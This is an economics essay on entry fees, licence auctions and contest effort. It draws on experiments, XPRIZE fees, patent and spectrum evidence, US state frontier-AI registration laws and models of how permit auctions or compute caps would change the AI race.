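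Prices rose after the auction and were higher than after the lottery. In Offerman and Potters' explanation, a firm that has just paid a lot for its licence starts with a loss, and people who are behind take more risks. Keeping the price high is a risk because a rival can undercut it and take the customers, but if the rival also keeps its price high, both earn more. Sellers who colluded in this way earned more on average, but their profits varied more. Competition returned as their losses shrank.

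A simpler explanation is that sellers add the cost of the licence to their price. Offerman and Potters attributed the higher prices mainly to this in an early version of the work, the 2000 working paper *Does Auctioning of Entry Licenses affect Consumer Prices?*, but the results in the 2006 article count against it. An auction raised prices when several sellers shared the market but not when there was a monopolist, who could add the licence cost to its price just as easily but had nobody to collude with.

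Firms can collude whatever their attitude to losses. In *Auctions as Coordination Devices*, Janssen (2004) argues that when two licences are for sale, a very high bid only makes sense for a firm that intends to keep prices high, so the winners can infer each other's intentions from the auction.

The effect may not occur outside the laboratory. *Do auctions and forced divestitures increase competition?* (2008) studied the Dutch government's auctions of the rights to run motorway petrol stations and found that the auctions alone had no discernible effect on prices. Offerman and Potters had warned that the sellers in their experiment all had the same costs. When firms' costs differ, an auction tends to select those with the lowest costs, which pushes prices down and could cancel the effect of collusion.

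In a research tournament, colluding would mean doing less research. Suppose two firms compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100. If they compete normally, each spends 25 and expects a profit of 25. If both spend only 10, each expects 40. A firm that spends only 10 takes a risk much like the seller's, because its rival can respond by spending 21.6, which raises the rival's expected profit to 46.8 and cuts the firm's own to 21.6. If an expensive auction makes firms more willing to take that risk, it could lower effort without reducing the number of contestants. That would be bad for a sponsor but good for a designer who wants firms to hold back. This reasoning extrapolates from prices to research, and the contest experiments were unlikely to detect such an effect because Duffy and colleagues' students met new opponents each time and Boosey and colleagues' students never saw what their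 rivals spent.

### From students to firms

The amount of overspending is the least certain part of these results. The Irvine students were playing for $10 with money the experimenters had given them, including money for the fee. A student who paid 40 points to enter gave up $4, and only if the computer picked that contest for payment. A firm spends its own money or its investors' and may have to close if it loses.

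In *Licensed to Deal*, Dillon and Tomaselli (2025) ran an experiment in a low-income country that sold actual firms business licences for new markets. Bids were about one-fifth as high when the stakes were real. Mean bids were also 61 percent lower in open auctions, where firms learn from one another's bids, than in sealed ones. These firms were buying access to a market rather than a place in a contest, so one can't simply use these figures to correct the students' bids. But the results suggest that firms' caution depends on what they stand to lose and what they can learn from their rivals.

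Firms also have people whose job is to work out whether a project will be profitable. If they resemble the students who answered the trick questions correctly, a fee should restrain their spending more than it restrained the average student's. But firms face a harder problem, because they have to guess the prize, the number of potential rivals and the exact formula for winning, all of which the students knew. The firm that enters may be the one with the most optimistic guess.

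Excess entry fell with experience in Boosey and colleagues' experiment but did not disappear. When the charge was high and the number of entrants was disclosed, entry averaged 43 percent over all 40 rounds and 37 percent over the last 15, against a prediction of 23 percent. Even in those last 15 rounds, students who entered at the high charge earned less than those who stayed out. A firm may enter only a few major research races in its lifetime, so it has far less opportunity to learn from its mistakes than these students had.

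## Entry charges in prize competitions, patents and spectrum

Inventors and firms pay their own money to compete when they register for a prize competition, keep a patent in force or buy a licence to use radio spectrum. Prize competitions most resemble research tournaments, but their fees are usually tiny. Economists have measured the effect of a large increase in patent fees. Spectrum licences are the best place to look for effects of entry charges on later spending, because operators can pay huge sums for them before building anything.

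### Registration fees at XPRIZE

The XPRIZE Foundation, a non-profit, runs competitions for new technology. Teams pay their own research costs and judges award the prizes, much as in a research tournament. But the teams keep their inventions and can sell them, so they aren't competing only for the prize. Some of the contests are also races. The Google Lunar X PRIZE offered $20 million of its $30 million purse to the first team to land a privately funded craft on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back pictures.

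Entry to the lunar contest was unusually expensive. Under the X PRIZE Foundation's (2007) rules, a team paid $10,000 if it registered by the end of 2008, $30,000 in 2009 and $50,000 in 2010. The foundation refunded the fee only if it rejected the application. It spent the fees on processing, judging and training each team's public outreach officer, so they did not increase the prize.

Other XPRIZE contests have charged much less. According to guidelines that EdTechReview reproduced, teams paid $500 to enter the Global Learning XPRIZE, a contest for software that teaches children to read, write and do arithmetic. XPRIZE Wildfire, which offers $11 million in prizes for detecting and putting out fires, also charged $500. A draft of XPRIZE's *Carbon Removal* page lists that contest's fee as $250, or $25 for student teams.

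The table compares fees with purses and numbers of teams. For XPRIZE Healthspan, a contest for treatments that restore muscle, brain and immune function in older people, it lists only the late registration fee. Counts of registered teams come from The Space Review (2011) for the lunar contest, Washington University in St. Louis' *Lenze named XPRIZE Healthspan semifinalist* (2025) for Healthspan, and XPRIZE announcements, including XPRIZE (2026), for the other two.

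| Competition | Purse | Fee | Fee per $1 million of purse | Registered teams | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Lunar | $30 million | $10,000 to $50,000 | $333 to $1,667 | 29 | No winner |
| Global Learning | $15 million | $500 | $33 | 198 | Two of 5 finalists shared the grand prize |
| Carbon Removal | $100 million | $250 | $2.50 | 1,334 | One of 20 finalists won the grand prize |
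| Healthspan | $101 million | $10,000 to $100,000 (late) | $99 to $990 | More than 600 | 20 finalists |

Excluding Healthspan, the contests with lower entry fees drew more teams, as the theory predicts. But landing on the Moon is also much harder than writing software. Gruener reported in *X Prize, Google Set On 10 Teams In $30 Million Race* that 567 potential teams asked for registration details in the lunar contest's first six months, and ten registered. The $10,000 fee was probably not the main obstacle for most of the others. Since nobody ran the same contest with two different fees, the table cannot separate the effect of the fee from that of the task, the purse or the publicity.

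The lunar fee rose during the contest, but later registrations do not clearly show how the increase affected entry. Physics Today's *19 teams to compete for Google's lunar prize money* (2009) counted 19 teams in August 2009, after the fee had tripled, and about ten more joined before registration closed at the end of 2010. An approaching deadline makes teams register whatever the fee. The X PRIZE Foundation had also guaranteed that teams that sent an early letter of intent would pay no more than $10,000, so some of the late entrants may not have faced the higher fee.

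### What such small fees can do

XPRIZE's entry fees are very small compared with what teams spend. XPRIZE estimated that the five Global Learning finalists spent about $200 million and that all 198 teams together spent nearly $300 million. The other 193 teams therefore spent an average of about half a million dollars each, a thousand times the fee.

Total spending was about 20 times the purse, although contestants in the lottery model never spend more than the prize is worth to them. Some teams may have spent too much, and some of the work might have been done without the contest. But many teams were probably also competing for customers, investors and reputation, which would help to explain why they paid the $500 fee. If 198 equal teams competed only for the $15 million purse, each would expect a profit of $383, less than the fee. If winning was worth $300 million, each would expect about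 $7,700, so the purse alone is a poor guide to how high a fee contestants will pay.

XPRIZE's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Wildfire describe the fee as a "simple qualifier" to ensure that teams are serious and have the resources to compete. A $500 fee may well discourage someone who would register on a whim, but it is a weak test of resources in a contest where a team has ten minutes to find and put out a fire, without human help, somewhere in 1,000 square kilometres. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for Carbon Removal say only that the fee helps to separate out teams that are not serious.

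The early work XPRIZE requires seems to screen teams more strictly. By early 2022, 1,133 teams had joined the Carbon Removal contest, but XPRIZE received only 287 complete and relevant submissions for its first $1 million awards (XPRIZE, 2022). The other teams could still compete for the grand prize, so not all of them had given up. In the Shell Ocean Discovery XPRIZE, an ocean-mapping contest, 21 of 32 teams advanced after submitting technical documents, according to JAMSTEC's *Competition Overview*. The lunar application required essays on how the team would launch, land and move its craft. Giebe's suggestion of choosing contestants by their proposals is therefore close to what XPRIZE already does.

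XPRIZE set the late fee for Healthspan at $10,000 for teams joining between the first and second rounds of awards, and at $100,000 for teams joining after the second, when a newcomer can see which teams are left. In 2026 XPRIZE named 20 finalists, who will compete for up to $81 million (*20 Healthspan Finalist Teams Advance in the Race to Extend Healthy Aging*). If one newcomer joined them in a lottery contest for that sum, each of the 21 teams, assumed equal, would expect a profit of about $184,000 before any late fee. The $100,000 fee would take more than half of the newcomer's profit. XPRIZE can waive or reduce the fee for universities and non-profits, and it can reject a late applicant that is willing to pay.

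### Patent fees and weak inventions

A patent system resembles a research tournament less closely. Inventors bear the cost of failed research, but no sponsor sets a prize, and one inventor's patent usually doesn't stop another from getting one. Inventors also pay patent fees after the invention exists, so these fees work more like the submission fees in Whitmeyer's model than like entry fees.

The Patent Law Amendment Act of 1982 raised the cost of keeping a US patent for its full term from $239 to $3,200, according to the patent-law blog Written Description (2015). De Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2018), in *Are patent fees effective at weeding out low‐quality patents?*, tested whether this more than thirteenfold increase discouraged poor applications.

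They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by the law with the change in a similar, unaffected group. If average quality rises by five points in the first group and by three in the second, the method attributes the extra two points to the law. This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

De Rassenfosse and Jaffe measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it, how many claims it contained, in how many jurisdictions the inventor sought protection, and how many times the owner renewed it. All four tend to be higher for more economically important patents. Renewals are an awkward measure here because a higher fee makes owners renew less often even if their patents are just as good.

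The higher fees weeded out about 10 percent of the patents in the lowest-quality tenth. An earlier version of the paper, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2014), put the figure at 14 percent, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the analysis. In both versions, the great majority of the weakest patents survived a very large fee increase.

De Rassenfosse and Jaffe found the effect mainly among firms with more than 20 patents, rather than among small inventors, who have the least money. This is probably because a firm with many patents can rank them and drop the worst, while an inventor with only one has nothing to compare it with and may be too hopeful about it. If so, the fee improved firms' choices among their own patents more than it removed weak firms. An entry fee would do the same only in a tournament that lets a firm enter several projects. The lunar contest allowed this and charged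 separately for each entry.

Written Description points out that economic value is only one way to judge a patent. A patent that an examiner should have refused may still earn its owner plenty of money, so a higher fee won't remove it. Similarly, a tournament fee selects contestants who expect to profit, which benefits the sponsor only if the contest rewards what the sponsor wants.

### Why a licence payment might not affect investment

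Mobile phones use radio frequencies, which governments license in blocks to a small number of operators. Many governments auction the licences, and these sales are the closest real example here of an entry auction. The competition that follows is less like a research tournament, because several operators can make money at once. Spectrum is also useful in itself, because an operator with more of it can carry the same traffic with fewer masts.

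A payment is sunk if the firm cannot get it back, whatever it does next. Suppose an operator can build a mast for $10 million that will bring in $12 million. It gains $2 million by building the mast whether its licence cost $100 million or $1 billion, so the price of the licence should not affect the decision to build. For the same reason, an entry fee does not change a contestant's best effort against given rivals.

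The argument does not cover charges that a firm can still avoid. An operator can often avoid an annual fee by handing back its spectrum, so the fee affects whether it keeps a service going. Communications Chambers' *Recurring spectrum fees* (2018) argues that such fees may harm investment without making operators use spectrum better, since operators already have good reason to weigh the cost of masts against the cost of buying more spectrum.

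Expected future fees can also discourage investment. If the government charges more for renewal when the network is more profitable, building a mast raises the renewal fee. If that increase took a quarter of the $12 million the mast brings in, the operator would keep $9 million, less than the mast costs.

### How debt and market structure can make it matter

A sunk payment can still affect investment if the firm borrowed to make it. Suppose an operator borrows $1 billion for a licence, and its network turns out to earn only $800 million. A further investment of $100 million would bring in $150 million. If the shareholders provide the money, earnings rise to $950 million, but the lenders are owed $1 billion and take all of it. So the shareholders refuse, although the investment is worth more than it costs. If the licence had cost $500 million, the shareholders would have invested, because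 they would have kept the whole gain.

An operator that can repay its debts may still find it harder to raise money. A mast that returns 8 percent a year is worth building with money borrowed at 6 percent. If lenders demand 10 percent because the operator is already heavily in debt, the operator won't build it. The sunk-payment argument assumes a firm can always finance a profitable project on the same terms, which is more realistic for a large, profitable company than for a new one.

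An expensive licence can also reduce the number of operators. Each remaining operator has more customers to serve, which makes a mast more worthwhile, but less reason to fear losing customers to a better network. Investment per operator could therefore rise or fall. In the lottery contest, going from three contestants to two raises each one's spending but lowers the total. Oxera's *5G spectrum* also stresses licensing's effects on welfare when it changes the industry's structure or which firms are in it.

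### Evidence from mobile markets

Economists have to define an expensive licence before they can study its effects. *Global Spectrum Pricing Methodology* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, divides a licence's cost by its bandwidth, its length and the revenue of the local mobile market. Before an adjustment for the cost of capital, a 20-year licence for 20 megahertz that costs $200 million works out at $500,000 per megahertz per year, or $100 for each million dollars of revenue in a market with revenue of $5 billion.

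Even on this measure, a high price may only reflect other conditions. Operators bid more when they expect demand to grow, and growing demand also encourages them to invest. They also bid more when the government releases too little spectrum, and the shortage slows their networks regardless of what they pay. Simply comparing countries with high and low spectrum prices could therefore understate or overstate the harm done by the payment.

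*Spectrum fees and market performance* (Cambini and Garelli, 2017) covers operators in 24 countries from 2005 to 2014. It finds no statistically significant relationship between industry revenue and either licence fees or the amount of spectrum available. This fits the sunk-payment argument only loosely, because the study measured revenue, not investment. There may also be an effect too small or too variable for the data to detect.

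Kuroda and Baquero (2017) used data from 47 countries between 2000 and 2008 and found that countries that used auctions had 2 to 9 percent lower take-up of third-generation (3G) mobile services, according to *The Impact of Spectrum Prices on Consumers*, a technical report for GSMA. Their estimate concerns the use of auctions, not the price paid. It can be consistent with Cambini and Garelli's finding, since an industry that loses 5 percent of its customers and charges the rest 5.3 percent more has the same revenue as before.

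Using data from 30 countries between 2007 and 2016, GSMA's *Effective Spectrum Pricing in Europe* (2017) found lower quality and take-up of mobile broadband where spending on spectrum was high. Richard Marsden of NERA Economic Consulting, quoted in TelecomTV's *GSMA report shows high spectrum prices threaten high quality, affordable mobile broadband*, has said that research no longer supports the old belief that licence costs don't affect consumers or investment. GSMA's members pay for the licences, so it has an interest in concluding that high prices do harm. According to TelecomTV's *GSMA says spectrum auctions can distort operator costs and performance*, GSMA has also acknowledged that the effect of price is hard to isolate because countries differ in so many other ways.

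The timing and amount of spectrum affect network quality. GSMA's *The impact of spectrum prices* (2019) estimates that operators who received fourth-generation (4G) spectrum at least two years earlier covered 11 to 16 percentage points more of the population, other things being equal. It also estimates that an extra 20 megahertz raised average download speeds by up to 15 percent. A government that delays a sale or withholds spectrum to get a better price can therefore reduce coverage and speeds, even if the payment itself does no harm.

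Kuś (2023) examined whether Poland's expensive 4G auction slowed the building of networks, using speed tests from 2017 to 2020 and official reports. Studying one country avoids some of the problems of comparing very different markets. But we can't observe how quickly Poland would have built its networks if the licences had sold cheaply, so slow progress after the auction would not by itself show that the price caused it.

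The claim that a large payment never affects later investment looks too strong, because there are sound financial reasons to expect an effect. The claim that high prices generally damage networks is also unproven. These studies look at revenue, take-up, coverage and speed. None of these directly measures what operators invest, and they also depend on demand and on the spectrum itself.

### Who enters, how many enter and what they spend

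The patent results suggest that a fee mainly removes the entries their owners value least. An auction also selects by willingness to pay, but a spectrum bid can reflect what an operator would lose without a licence. Suppose new frequencies would add $100 million to an existing operator's profits, and losing them to a rival would cost it $300 million of its current business. It will pay up to $400 million. A newcomer that could earn $300 million from the same frequencies has no existing business to protect, so it loses the auction even though it would make better use of them. GSMA attributes most of Europe's unusually high prices to policies that encouraged operators to bid defensively.

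Selection can improve without a large fall in the number of entrants. If a fee eliminates 10 percent of the patents in the lowest-quality tenth and no others, the total falls by only 1 percent. In spectrum auctions, the government usually decides how many licences to sell, so a high price reduces the number of operators only if a licence goes unsold or a winner later fails or merges.

An entry fee can put a firm that is short of cash at a disadvantage, even if it is as good at research as its rival, because it has less left to spend on research. Suppose two equally capable firms compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100 and the entry fee is 20. If both can raise whatever they need, each spends 25 on research, just as it would without the fee. If one of them has only 35 and cannot borrow, it has 15 left after paying the fee. Its rival's best response is to spend 23.7, so total research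 spending falls from 50 to 38.7 even though both firms still enter. Without the fee, the poorer firm could have afforded to spend 25.

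## What frontier AI developers pay, or could be asked to pay, to compete

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face no charge as large as the price of a spectrum licence. From 1 January 2027, New York and Illinois will require the largest of them to pay before they may develop a model. Each state will charge them only for a share of its cost of supervising them.

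### Charges in New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic have to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

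The registration rule in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid "the required share". The state divides the cost of administering the Act among the developers, but the rule doesn't set a dollar amount or specify whether the shares are equal or depend on each company's size. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years.

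Payment is therefore a legal condition of developing a model, but the rule gives New York no power to refuse a company that files and pays, and sets no limit on how many may do so. The penalties are modest. After a hearing, the state can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file ($365,000 a year), plus an amount equal to any assessment it owes.

Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Section 18 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* makes filing and payment a condition of developing a frontier model, in almost the same words as New York's law. Developers renew their statements every year. The state's emergency management agency estimates its costs for the current year, adds any shortfall from earlier years, and charges each developer its share. The law again sets no amount.

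Illinois also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. No other American state has such a rule, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have worked with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first. With little competition, auditors could charge a lot, so the audit may well cost a developer more than registration does.

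A developer can start work without an audit, however. The audit requirement begins 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, or at the start of 2028 if that is later. A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for doing so again.

### California and the European Union

California does not require frontier developers to register, so it charges them no registration fee. In September 2026 it adopted two laws about the people who check AI systems.

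The first, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. These organizations may charge developers market rates, but the law expressly does not require anyone to hire one before developing a model. A developer may still choose to pay for an audit, because a court can take it into account if someone sues the developer over harm caused by its system.

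The second law contains something like an entry fee, but auditors pay it. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 onwards anyone who sells an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must be registered. The state will set an annual fee no higher than the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, enough to keep a small firm out.

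The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. They must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Compliance costs money, but the chapter containing these duties sets no fee for permission to develop a model.

| Law | Who pays | Amount | Condition of developing a model? |
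|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A share of the state's costs, no sum set | Yes, from 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, registration | Large frontier developers | A share of the state's costs, no sum set | Yes, from 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, audit | Large frontier developers | Whatever the auditor charges | No, but compulsory every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody has to pay | None | No |
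| California AB 1405 | Auditors | An annual fee capped at the scheme's costs, no sum set | No |
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Nobody pays a fee under this chapter | None | No |

### Why these charges are not entry fees

New York and Illinois cannot raise their charges to keep weak developers out without changing their laws, which tie the charges to the cost of supervision.

The revenue threshold also means that companies pay after they have succeeded. Suppose a new company raises $5 billion from investors and trains a frontier model before it has any customers. It pays neither state anything. If it then earns $2 billion in its first year of sales, it owes its first assessment the year after. An entry fee comes before the contest, but this charge reaches an independent newcomer only once it has a large business. (A newcomer owned by a large technology company gets no such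 grace, because its affiliates' revenue counts.)

Sharing a fixed cost also has the odd effect that each new entrant lowers what the others pay. If four developers split a $10 million bill equally, each pays $2.5 million. If a fifth qualifies, each pays $2 million, so the newcomer saves each established developer $500,000. Under a fixed entry fee, a newcomer would not change what the others pay.

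The charges make more sense as a way of paying for supervision. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that legislatures may set up an AI regulator and then underfund it. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls on AI chips. It has had support from both parties but, in his account, too little funding to do this well. A regulator that can bill developers for its costs is less exposed to this problem.

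### How large the charges are

New York's budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to implement the RAISE Act, according to *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a report by the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua. This is a budget figure, not a charge to developers, but it gives an idea of what they might have to cover. If five developers shared the whole sum equally, each would pay $2.08 million, or 0.4 percent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

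It is also small next to the cost of computing. Suppose a rented AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, just enough to reach the legal threshold, then takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million. The $2.08 million share would add 1.5 percent to the cost of that run. If Illinois spent as much as New York, the two charges together would add 3 percent. A developer's full computing bill is much larger, because it also covers experiments and running models for customers, so the charges would be a smaller percentage of that bill.

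A fee of $2.08 million is very unlikely to change who competes. In a lottery contest among five equal developers, each expects a profit of one twenty-fifth of the prize, so the fee would deter a developer only if the prize were worth less than $52 million, which is less than the training run costs.

### Proposals to license developers

A licence differs from registration because the government can refuse it or take it away. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models to get a licence from an independent body. To keep it, they would have to test their models, manage risks and report incidents. Both proposals would have granted licences on the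 basis of safety, and neither capped the number of licences or auctioned them.

Ball proposes a voluntary alternative. The government would authorize private bodies to check whether developers take enough care, and a developer that passed would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models. Any number of developers could take part, and the government could authorize any number of private bodies, which would compete on cost and methods. Ball expects private money, including philanthropy, to be available to fund these bodies, and the scheme is not meant to raise revenue for the government. He credits much of the idea to Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, whose version would require companies to buy regulation from a private regulator.

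He also describes, without endorsing it, a government-backed "Compute Reserve" that would work rather like a central bank, increasing or reducing the computing available on the world market as policymakers saw fit. This would limit the total computing developers could use but would not directly limit the number of developers.

None of these laws or proposals would auction a fixed number of developer places, and none would tax training. A government designing an auction would first have to decide what a permit allows. If it sold five places, each holder could train any number of models of any size. If it sold 50 tradable permits a year, each good for 10²⁶ operations, legal training runs could use no more than 5 × 10²⁷ operations a year in total, but one company could buy every permit and become the only frontier developer. A government would prefer the first design if it worried about the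 number of competitors, and the second if it worried about the scale of training.

A 10 percent tax on training would add $14 million to the cost of the run at the legal threshold and $139 million to the cost of a run ten times as large. Unlike an entry fee, the tax would be lower if the developer trained less.

The government would also have to decide where the money goes, for example to safety research or the general budget. Cost-recovery rules like those in New York and Illinois would not be enough, because a successful auction could easily raise far more than the cost of supervision.

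### Whether licensing protects incumbents

Critics of licensing often argue that it protects the companies that already dominate the field. Ball explains how this can happen without corruption. A regulator of a complicated technology usually knows less about it than the companies it oversees, so it relies on their advice, and over time the rules come to suit them. A rule that every developer must employ 50 safety engineers, for instance, would be little burden to a company with thousands of staff but could stop a new one.

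Thresholds based on model size protect small companies only temporarily, in his view, because the frontier keeps moving. If computing gets 30 percent cheaper every year, the $139 million training run will cost about $23 million after five years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. The $500 million revenue test in New York and Illinois solves much of this problem. A company with less revenue is exempt from the registration charge and the audit, whatever the size of its model, but it still has to publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents.

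Supporters of licensing make a similar reply. Altman told the Senate subcommittee that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects, and a licence required only above a high threshold would leave most of them alone. But a growing company reaches the threshold just as it becomes a serious rival to the established ones. This objection is much stronger against a permit auction than against an open licence. If every company that meets the safety standard can have a licence, a company that can pay for a frontier training run can probably pay for the application too. If there are only five permits and all are taken, it has to wait for one or outbid another company. Established companies can bid more because they also have existing profits to protect, as mobile operators do in spectrum auctions.

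Even registration fees can favour large companies if states divide the cost equally. Suppose five developers with combined revenue of $50 billion must cover New York's $10.4 million, and the smallest has revenue of $500 million. The smallest would pay $2.08 million under equal shares, the same as a rival 40 times its size, but only $104,000 if shares were based on revenue.

Ball is less worried than many critics about AI companies seeking protection, since he thinks technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He worries more about others whose business AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. If one agency could withhold permission to develop AI, they would all know where to lobby. They might ask for slower development, or for a rule that a licensed professional must check any AI work that competes with theirs. Licensing could then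 hurt the leading developers as well as newcomers.

People who think the race itself is dangerous may want fewer developers, partly because a small group is easier to supervise. For them, keeping some companies out is the purpose of the scheme, and the remaining problem is the profit and power it gives to the companies that get licences. An auction could recover some of the profit for the public, but limiting licence holders' power would need separate rules on how they may use their models and whom they must serve.

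## What a licence fee or permit auction would do to the AI race

A government could directly limit the number of frontier developers by selling only a few permits. It is much less clear whether the remaining developers would spend less or take more care. Unlike a research sponsor, a government cannot correct the result by changing the prize.

### Five developers and a $500 billion prize

Suppose five equal developers compete for a prize worth $500 billion. The figures in the table, in billions of dollars, are calculated from this assumed prize and the contest formulas, and are not forecasts.

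| | Developers | Effort each | Total effort | Payments for entry | Total outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lottery contest** | | | | | |
| Free entry | 5 | 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Fee of 10 | 5 | 80 | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Fee of 50 | 3 | 111 | 333 | 150 | 483 |
| Auction of two permits | 2 | 125 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| **All-pay auction** | | | | | |
| Free entry | 5 | 100 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Auction of two permits | 2 | 250 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

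In the lottery contest, each of the five developers expects a profit of $20 billion before any fee, so a smaller fee deters nobody. That is nearly 10,000 times what each would pay if the five split New York's budget for its AI law equally. If developers can see who has entered, a fee of $50 billion leaves three in the race, because a fourth would expect a profit of only $31 billion before the fee. If they had to decide without seeing each other's choices, each would enter about two thirds of the time, and expected total effort would be $330 billion, almost the same as with three entrants.

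An auction of two permits has a larger effect. Each developer would pay up to $125 billion for a place in a two-way contest, and bidding among five equal developers pushes the price to about that level. Total effort falls from $400 billion to $250 billion, but each permit holder spends $125 billion on effort instead of $80 billion. The lower total makes the race safer if every dollar of research carries its own small chance of disaster, but the auction could make the race more dangerous if the danger comes from how fast the leading developer moves.

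The auction also raises the total that investors must spend from $400 billion to $500 billion, but half of the money goes to the government and buys no research.

In an all-pay auction between equals, selling two permits leaves total effort at $500 billion. Together, the two permit holders expect to spend the full value of the prize competing for it, so a permit has no expected value and sells for almost nothing. A fee could have a more drastic effect, because if developers can see who has entered, even a small fee leaves only one developer, which would end the race by creating a monopoly.

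### When fewer developers means a bigger prize

Excluding three developers may raise the prize, because two companies can usually charge customers more than five can. If the prize rose to $800 billion, two permit holders in a lottery contest would spend $400 billion in total, as much as five did for the smaller prize. The government would have fewer developers to supervise, but they would do as much research in total as the five did.

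A limit on computing avoids this problem. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a system of computing permits modelled on the European Union's carbon market, which caps total emissions and lets polluters trade permits. Christoph would weight the computing permits by risk to reward developers for safety work and independent evaluation.

Suppose all effort consists of computing and the government sells tradable permits that cover $250 billion of it. In the lottery contest, five developers bid the permit price up to 60 cents per dollar of computing. Each then buys $50 billion of computing and $30 billion of permits. Its total outlay is still $80 billion and its expected profit still $20 billion, so nobody leaves. Total effort falls to $250 billion, as it does when the government sells two places, but each developer does less research, whereas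 selling two places leads each remaining developer to do more.

The cap also reduces effort in an all-pay auction, where limiting entry doesn't. The permit price rises to $1 per dollar of computing, so developers still spend $500 billion in total, but only $250 billion of it goes to effort. A bigger prize would raise the permit price but not effort. The cap's main weakness is that developers also compete through better algorithms, so they would shift some of their money into finding those.

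### Why each lab may slow down when a rival leaves

In the lottery contest, the remaining developers each work harder when a rival leaves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a preprint with an illustrative calibration, finds the opposite. In Gan's model, the main drawback of going faster is danger rather than expense.

Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab usually knows more about controlling its systems by the time it reaches a given level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Otherwise, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and each year of lead over a rival multiplies a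 lab's odds of beating that rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning.

| Labs | Computing each lab devotes to capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Most of the figures in the row for three labs are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then set the advantage of a lead at the level that makes three labs devote half their computing to research. The other two rows are results, although four labs would exceed 95 percent if Gan did not reserve 5 percent of computing for safety.

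Labs race harder when there are more of them, mainly because a lab that slows down alone then does less for safety. With two labs, a lab that slowed down by one month would lose about 2.5 percent of its expected value, mostly because its chance of the prize would fall. The loss is nearly the same with three labs (2.8 percent) or four (2.7 percent). But slowing down alone removes half of the hazard that all the labs would remove together when there are two labs, and only a quarter when there are four. A lab therefore slows down only if a month's delay by the whole industry would raise the chance of survival by at least about 5 percent of its current level with two labs, 8 percent with three, or 11 percent with four.

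In a lottery contest, a developer pays the full cost of its own effort however many rivals it has, so adding rivals only weakens its incentive to spend. In Gan's model, by contrast, research costs the labs no money, and each lab weighs a smaller share of the danger against its own gain as the number of labs grows.

That depends on how he measures danger. He assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same for any number of labs, so each additional lab reduces every other lab's part of it. In a variant of the model, each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. The share of computing that labs spend on research can then fall as labs are added, but total risk still rises in his calibrated cases, which run from one lab to five. To prevent this, labs would have to slow down enough to offset the hazard each new lab adds. If every lab kept half its computing on research, the risk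 of catastrophe would be 60 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 84 percent with four.

Gan compares different numbers of labs but does not model a fee or an auction. In his model, a fee that every lab could pay from its own cash would leave the pace of research unchanged, just as a spectrum licence need not affect investment once it has been paid for. A fee matters if it removes a lab from the race or if labs borrow to pay it.

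Removing a lab is also a weak substitute for limiting speed. Cutting the number of labs from three to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, while a rule that delays all three labs by 12 months lowers it to 47 percent. If a rule could delay them for as long as was in their joint interest, the race would last 69 months and the probability would fall to 6 percent.

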